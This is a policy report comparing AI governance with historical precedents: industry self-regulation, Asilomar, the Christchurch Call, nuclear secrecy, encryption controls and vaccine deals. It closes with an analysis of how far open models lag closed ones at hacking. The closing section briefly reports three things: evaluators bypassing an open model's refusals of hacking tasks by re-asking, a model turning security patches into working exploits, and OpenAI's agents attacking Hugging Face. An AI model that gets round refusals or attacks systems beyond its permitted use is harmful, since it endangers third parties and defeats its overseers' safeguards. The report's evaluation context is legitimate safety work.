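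Andrew King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes are backed by a threat from campaigners or government. He also thought they needed impartial checks and a way to change their own rules. The certification studies suggest that impartial checks do little by themselves.

### Gene research and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from animal viruses.

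Scientists appear to have respected the moratorium almost everywhere, although it had no legal force. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, but that a few experiments would have to wait. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so they couldn't survive outside the lab.

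The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed rules in June 1976. Universities had to set up committees to review experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. The promise became enforceable within two years, without an act of Congress.

#### Why scientists complied

Scientists gave up little under the moratorium because it covered only a few kinds of experiment, it lasted months, and hardly anyone yet had a product to sell. Scientists and their staff were also the people most likely to catch a dangerous infection. The field was small enough for colleagues to know who was doing what, and scientists who wanted credit for an experiment had to publish the method, which would reveal a violation.

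After 1976, research funding mattered more. Most academic biologists in the United States needed grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so the agency could enforce its rules without going to court. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy. NIH cut his funding, and he lost his position as department head.

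Compliance was weaker where scientists were racing each other. Insulin was worth a great deal of money, and in 1977 several groups wanted to be the first to copy its gene. One of them, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again, but the public learned of the episode only months later.

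Scientists also hoped to keep Congress from regulating gene research. Members introduced more than a dozen bills on it in 1977 and 1978, scientists lobbied against them, and none became law. As experiments continued without the feared infections, NIH relaxed its rules, and by the early 1980s most of the work no longer needed special approval. The absence of infections may show that the precautions worked or that the original fears were exaggerated. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to think it had been a mistake.

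#### The companies outside the rules

NIH's control over grants gave it no power over companies that didn't need them. Genentech, the first well-known biotechnology company, opened in 1976, two months before NIH's rules appeared. The rules restricted batches of more than ten litres, which hardly affected universities but would have prevented a company from manufacturing.

Companies mostly chose to follow the rules anyway, and NIH created a voluntary scheme for them in 1980. Eli Lilly, for example, asked NIH for permission to exceed the ten-litre limit to make human insulin. The companies knew they would later need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a drug, and that an accident could revive the bills in Congress. Some places made the rules compulsory. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the federal rules to everyone doing the research there,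 whoever funded it.

Private companies, which the NIH rules did not cover, do the most advanced AI work. Anthropic's research does not depend on a public grant that a funder could threaten to withdraw. The nearest equivalent would be conditions on government contracts, land and electricity.

### Social media and the Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, decided to negotiate with the companies directly and asked Emmanuel Macron to lead the effort with her.

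Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron launched the Christchurch Call, a pledge to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online, in Paris two months after the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks. It resembles the recent AI agreements more than the older cases do, because two leaders bargained with a few powerful foreign companies over a technology their officials didn't control. Its initial supporters were seventeen countries, the European Commission, and eight companies and services: Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube. The Trump administration declined to join, citing free speech, but the American companies signed. The United States joined in 2021 under Biden.

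The companies promised to:

- prevent people from uploading and spreading terrorist and violent extremist content, and remove it permanently when they found it;
- reduce the risk of people broadcasting such content live;
- enforce their own terms of service and publish regular reports;
- review how their algorithms might lead users towards extremist content.

Governments promised to enforce existing laws and address the causes of extremism. Both sides promised to respect human rights and to work together in a crisis. The Call did not provide for an inspector or penalties.

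#### What changed afterwards

Companies were best at keeping their promises about emergencies. They already had a joint body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which shares digital fingerprints of terrorist videos so that one company can block what another has found. In 2019 they agreed to turn it into an independent organisation with its own staff and adopted a procedure for responding to live attacks.

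One serious test of the procedure came in May 2022, when a gunman attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Amazon's streaming service Twitch cut off his broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, a great improvement on the response to the Christchurch attack. But someone had already copied the video, and one copy reached about three million views on a smaller company's site, which was slow to remove it.

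It is harder to check whether companies kept their promise about algorithms than whether a video is still online, because only the company can see why its system recommended a video. A review for the Call's second anniversary in 2021 relied largely on governments' and companies' own accounts of their progress, and leaders then made algorithms a priority for further work. In 2022, three years after the Paris meeting, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced a project to develop ways for outsiders to study the algorithms.

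Twitter's change of owner also weakened the Christchurch Call. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff. The next month, copies of the Christchurch video circulated on the site, and Twitter removed them after New Zealand's government contacted the company. Ardern had negotiated with the previous management, and the Call did not require the new owner to keep the same number of moderators. Musk has since signed the Accord for xAI.

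#### The turn to statute

Three weeks after the attack, and before the Call, Australia's parliament made it a crime for a company to fail to remove "abhorrent violent material" quickly, with fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover. Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 gave a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, power to order removals and demand information.

A 2021 European Union regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows fines of up to 10 per cent.

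These laws don't prove that the Call failed, because the European Commission had proposed its terrorism regulation in 2018, before the attack, and Britain had published its plans for online safety a month before the Paris meeting. But a voluntary agreement that satisfied governments would have weakened the case for such laws, and this one plainly didn't satisfy them. The laws also focus on what the Call left open, such as deadlines, audits, access to data and penalties.

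The Christchurch Call at least applied wherever the companies operated, whereas Australia's online safety law has been hard to apply abroad. In April 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X (formerly Twitter) to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid them only from users in Australia. A federal court refused to keep a worldwide ban on the videos in place, and the commissioner dropped the case.

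### The four cases beside the Accord

The table compares the arrangements at their most developed, except where it gives a date.

| | Checker | Sanction | Number of firms | How quickly the technology changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (United States) | Companies themselves, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | About 180 in 2000 | Over years, as companies rebuilt plants |
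| INPO | Its own staff and engineers from other plants | Higher insurance costs or suspension, with closure by the NRC in the background | 22 | Over decades |
| Gene research rules | University committees and NIH | Loss of grants | None at first, then volunteers | Over years |
| Christchurch Call | No formal checker | None | Eight companies and services at launch | Over months for new features |
| The Accord | An auditor each company chooses | None stated | Six | Over months |

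Like INPO, the Accord has few signatories, but its penalties are closer to those of the Christchurch Call. Its auditors provide a more formal check than the Call had. Responsible Care is the most worrying comparison, because it also had detailed management systems and eventually outside certifiers, but brought little measurable environmental benefit.

None of the older cases involved a technology that improved as quickly as AI. INPO can visit a plant every two years because the reactor will be much the same next time. If the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold between visits. King and Lenox needed six years of data from after Responsible Care began, so a similar study of the Accord would describe models that developers had long since replaced.

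Few outsiders can judge an AI model, since it has no equivalent of a factory's emissions figures or a reactor's count of emergency shutdowns. King and Lenox, who studied one of the most closely measured industries in the country, argued that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" and warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

Mistakes with AI models may also be harder to reverse. The NRC can close a reactor and a chemical company can shut a valve, but no auditor can get a model's weights back once a thief has copied them or a developer has published them. The Buffalo video is the closest parallel among the older cases.

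## Earlier controls on access to nuclear technology, encryption and vaccines

Governments tried to control who could have powerful or scarce technologies long before AI. After 1945 the United States kept its nuclear knowledge even from the British, who had helped produce it, and later granted access in exchange for inspections. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption but eventually gave up. In 2020 and 2021 leaders competed for a vaccine that few companies could make. The results depended largely on how easily others could make or copy the technology.

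### Nuclear secrecy and the break with Britain

President Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. Under it, American and British scientists working on the same part of the atomic bomb would share their research fully, but sharing designs for large plants needed separate approval. At Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944, the two leaders agreed to continue "full collaboration" after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it. These terms appear in Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum.

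The arrangement broke down soon after the war. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought this entitled Britain to American help in building reactors that make plutonium. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

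Congress then went much further with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which banned any exchange with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act also restricted data on making weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power. Anyone who passed on such data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Andrew Brown writes in a history of the period that, from the American point of view, the Act replaced all the wartime agreements.

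Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, had never seen the Quebec Agreement. "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act," he told Churchill in 1952, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Two leaders had made the agreement in secret, so legislators didn't know they were overriding it. Congress could override a private White House assurance about access to AI models in the same way.

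Britain still had uranium that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain built up far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947, partly to get that ore. Under a deal in January 1948 the United States received most of the available uranium, and Britain received information in nine agreed areas. Arneson admits that the United States shared less than Britain wanted, and blames the 1946 Act.

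American secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union or Britain from building an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested one in August 1949, four years after the first American test, and Britain followed in October 1952. Congress allowed much closer nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after the British had also exploded a hydrogen bomb and there was much less to keep from them.

### Atoms for Peace

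The United States had also proposed international control through the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Washington kept promoting the plan after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, although by then its technical basis "had largely evaporated", according to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021).

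President Dwight Eisenhower tried a different approach in *Atoms for Peace* (1953), a speech to the UN General Assembly. He accepted that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier and that other countries would eventually learn what the nuclear powers knew. He proposed that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would store it safely and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. He thought the plan could begin without waiting for "a completely acceptable system of world-wide inspection and control".

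The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the near-total ban with a system of conditional sharing. It let American companies own reactors under licence, and let the government share civilian technology with countries that signed an agreement. The bargain usually worked like this:

1. A government promised to use American nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes, and not to pass them on without permission.
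2. The United States supplied training, a research reactor and fuel. Early agreements lent a country only a few kilograms of uranium-235, in a form too dilute for a bomb.
3. The government kept records of the material and admitted inspectors, at first American ones and later staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.
4. If the government broke its promise, the United States could stop the supply of fuel and ask for its material back.

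Inspection was practical because nuclear fuel is physical. Inspectors can count fuel rods, seal containers and compare what they find with a plant's records, so anyone who diverts material has to falsify the records or explain a gap. The United States could also credibly threaten to cut off supplies to a country whose reactors needed American fuel.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 applied a similar exchange to most of the world. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspection. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Inspection also became the most common condition on nuclear exports, which gave suppliers some influence over countries outside the treaty, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*.

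#### What the bargain achieved and what it missed

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Giving countries nuclear technology in exchange for inspections probably helped keep the number down, but so did American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan, which gave those countries less reason to build their own weapons.

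India showed what could happen without inspection. In 1974 it exploded what it called a "peaceful" nuclear device, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012) recounts. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, in return for promises of peaceful use, but the IAEA did not inspect the reactor.

Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear cooperation in 1978. World Politics Review's *India’s Latest IAEA Deal Too Little, Too Late to Undo NPT Damage* describes how India remained largely cut off from nuclear trade until a 2008 agreement gave it reactors and uranium in return for more monitoring of its civilian plants. India kept its nuclear weapons. A supplier can punish a country for years and still offer it a deal, especially if the country is large and a useful ally.

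Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in the 1980s it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors checked only the material it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers, though only in countries that agree to them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Atoms for Peace may also have helped some countries towards a bomb, since running a research reactor teaches a physicist part of what a weapons programme requires. *The enduring effects of Atoms for Peace* (Lavoy, 2003) notes this criticism of a plan that was immensely popular in its day. The criticism is hard to settle, because some of those countries would have found the knowledge elsewhere. The inspection system was never the strictest available. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, from the Käte Hamburger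 Kolleg Aachen, points out that governments adopted the measures they were willing to accept.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In practice, ordinary American software sold abroad was mostly limited to 40-bit keys.

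A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find one by trial in three and a half hours. A 56-bit key would have taken the same machines up to 65,536 times as long, and no computer could have come close to finding a 128-bit key this way. American companies were usually not allowed to sell encryption with these longer keys to foreigners.

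The government also wanted access to encrypted calls within the United States. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones designed by the National Security Agency. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves to decrypt calls. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* identifies the chip and the export limits as the two main disputes of the period.

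Hardly anyone outside government bought phones with the Clipper chip. Companies didn't have to use the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to choose a phone when the US government held its encryption keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access to the key. The administration then tried other schemes for storing keys, which were no more successful.

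#### Why the export controls failed

Software costs almost nothing to copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Supporters meanwhile printed the program's code in a book, which they could export legally, and people overseas scanned the pages into computers.

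In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. A German bank that could not buy strong encryption from California could buy it from a Swiss or British supplier. US export controls cost American companies sales but did little to stop determined foreign buyers, so software companies joined civil liberties groups in opposing them.

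According to Hagemann's *The Crypto Wars Are Here Again*, the Clinton administration began to relax export controls on encryption in 1996. It moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules, and in 2000 it removed most limits on retail products. By the end of the decade policymakers had accepted that strong encryption benefited the economy, internet security and civil liberties, as New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* describes.

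The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. Through most of the 1990s many foreigners used weak encryption because it came with their American software, and few bothered to replace it. But some systems continued to support the weak export keys for years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make some websites and browsers use them, which put Americans at risk as well.

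### Leaders and the Pfizer vaccine

For several months from late 2020, almost every country wanted more doses than it could get of the Covid-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Other companies could not easily copy the vaccine, because making it required unusual ingredients and specialised factories.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, repeatedly telephoned Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive. In January 2021 Pfizer agreed to keep Israel well supplied with its Covid-19 vaccine, and Israel agreed to share national figures on infections, hospital admissions, deaths and vaccinations. Israel had about nine million people, and its four health funds kept electronic records on almost everyone. By late March about half the population had received two doses.

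The deal gave each side something it could not easily get elsewhere. Pfizer could see how its vaccine worked across a whole country, and Israel got doses while larger countries waited. Israel reportedly paid more per dose than the European Union. The Israeli government published a redacted version of the agreement, so Israelis could see what kind of data it would share but not all the terms. Both sides could easily check compliance by counting the deliveries and seeing whether the weekly figures arrived.

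Governments with vaccine factories on their territory had another advantage because they could stop doses from leaving. In January 2021 the European Union began to require permission for vaccine exports, and in March Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, which had a contract with the manufacturer.

#### Von der Leyen's messages

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, while the European Union was negotiating for more vaccine. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that "personal diplomacy" had played a big part in an order for 1.8 billion doses, according to pharmaphorum's *EC's von der Leyen loses bid to stop disclosure of Pfizer texts*. The order amounted to about four doses for every person in the EU. Demand later fell, and in 2023 the Commission renegotiated the contract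 to take fewer.

Matina Stevi, a journalist at the newspaper, asked for all the messages between the two from 1 January 2021 to 11 May 2022. The Commission refused. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU transparency in question after court ruling* (2025), it said that von der Leyen had not kept them and that they did not count as EU documents anyway. The campaign group Access Info (2025) explains that the Commission's internal rules required staff to register only documents with "important information which is not short-lived". This lets officials avoid keeping a record by deciding that a message is unimportant.

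On 14 May 2025, in *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union annulled the Commission's refusal to release the messages. Courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says it does not have a document. But the journalist had produced enough evidence that the messages had existed. The Commission therefore had to give a plausible explanation for not having them, and it had not done so.

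According to L'Unione Sarda's *The “secret” messages between von der Leyen and Pfizer CEO*, the judges cancelled the Commission's decision, and the Commission had about two months to appeal. They did not order anyone to publish the messages, and the ruling came four years after the negotiations. It was still useful to anyone seeking records of a leader's private dealings with a company, because an institution can't end the matter by saying it has nothing to hand over, although a court can't restore deleted messages.

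### Why some controls lasted

Nuclear suppliers and vaccine makers could set terms because buyers had few alternatives. The encryption controls met almost none of the conditions for effective control. The table applies the same conditions to closed AI models, which customers reach over the internet, and to open-weight models.

| | Few suppliers? | Hard to copy? | Something to inspect? | Something valuable to exchange? |
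|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology in the 1950s | Yes | Yes | Reactors and fuel | Reactors, fuel and training |
| Encryption in the 1990s | No | No | Very little | Little that buyers couldn't get elsewhere |
| Pfizer's vaccine in early 2021 | Yes | Yes | Deliveries | Doses for money or data |
| Closed AI models | Yes, for the strongest | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | Data centres and chips | Access to the strongest models |
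| Open-weight AI models | No, after release | No | Very little, after release | Little, since the model is free |

A closed model is in one way easier to control than uranium, because customers send questions and receive answers but never have the model. The developer can therefore cut a customer off at once, as Anthropic did after the June export order. A country that has received a reactor, by contrast, can keep running it until its fuel runs out.

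Closed models can still leak. A thief might copy the weights, a banned user might buy access through an intermediary, and a competitor might train its own model on a stronger model's answers. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the American bomb project and concluded that even very tight security would leave rival AI developers close behind.

Inspectors would find it easier to check hardware than software. Training a frontier model takes very many advanced chips, which only a few companies make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the NPT and the IAEA as among the strongest precedents for inspecting this computing power. In another study in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early.

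But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a model's published weights have no close nuclear equivalent. An inspector might learn that a company was training a new model but would have little chance of finding everyone who had downloaded an old one, because no inspection system could cover every home computer. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year, according to its *Open-weight models*.

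Some researchers have proposed an AI version of Eisenhower's offer. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also discusses, would have countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together deny chips to governments that refused to take part. The offer's value would depend partly on how much better the shared models were than models available for free.

### How far behind are open models?

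Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates.

| What researchers measured | Open models studied | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Leading models up to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Leading models from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (AISI) | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
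| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two groups use different tests, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap in hacking ability has widened since the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the shorter end of its range for narrow tasks and the longer end for simulated attacks on a whole network. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer such tests.

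The gap between open and closed models may be larger than public tests show. *How far behind are open models* argues that it is almost twice as large. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the sudden jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. If open models follow six or seven months behind, one should reach that level around the end of 2026.

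An open model can do harm before it matches the most capable models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. In AISI's simulated network, an attack attempt of a fixed length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

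Safeguards also protect less once the weights are public. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The developer of an open model can't monitor everyone who uses it or ban a criminal.

For hacking, restricting the best closed models seems to give defenders about half a year before anyone can download a similar model. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb. The 30 days of government access in Trump's June order fit easily within half a year. But a restriction that lasts longer than the lag achieves little unless officials also persuade developers not to release the weights of dangerous models. The White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

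Restricting open models would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such models can prevent millions of attacks, but critics reply that criminals adapt in a week, much faster than a hospital can.

### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2024) argues that the right precedent depends on the AI system. Nuclear-style international control may suit a dangerous system that takes large resources to acquire and has physical parts that governments can monitor. For a dangerous system that is easy to obtain, he suggests genetic engineering as a precedent and advises caution about copying the approach to encryption. Publishing a model's weights can move it from the first group to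 the second.

Others reject the nuclear comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison raises expectations too high and distracts governments from practical rules for particular sectors. Other critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about its danger in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

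These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison is useful, because it can show why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. The differences matter most for openly released models. Eisenhower could offer other countries reactors in return for inspection because they had few other places to get them. An American president offering a closed AI model on similar terms has to compete with a free model that is a few months older.
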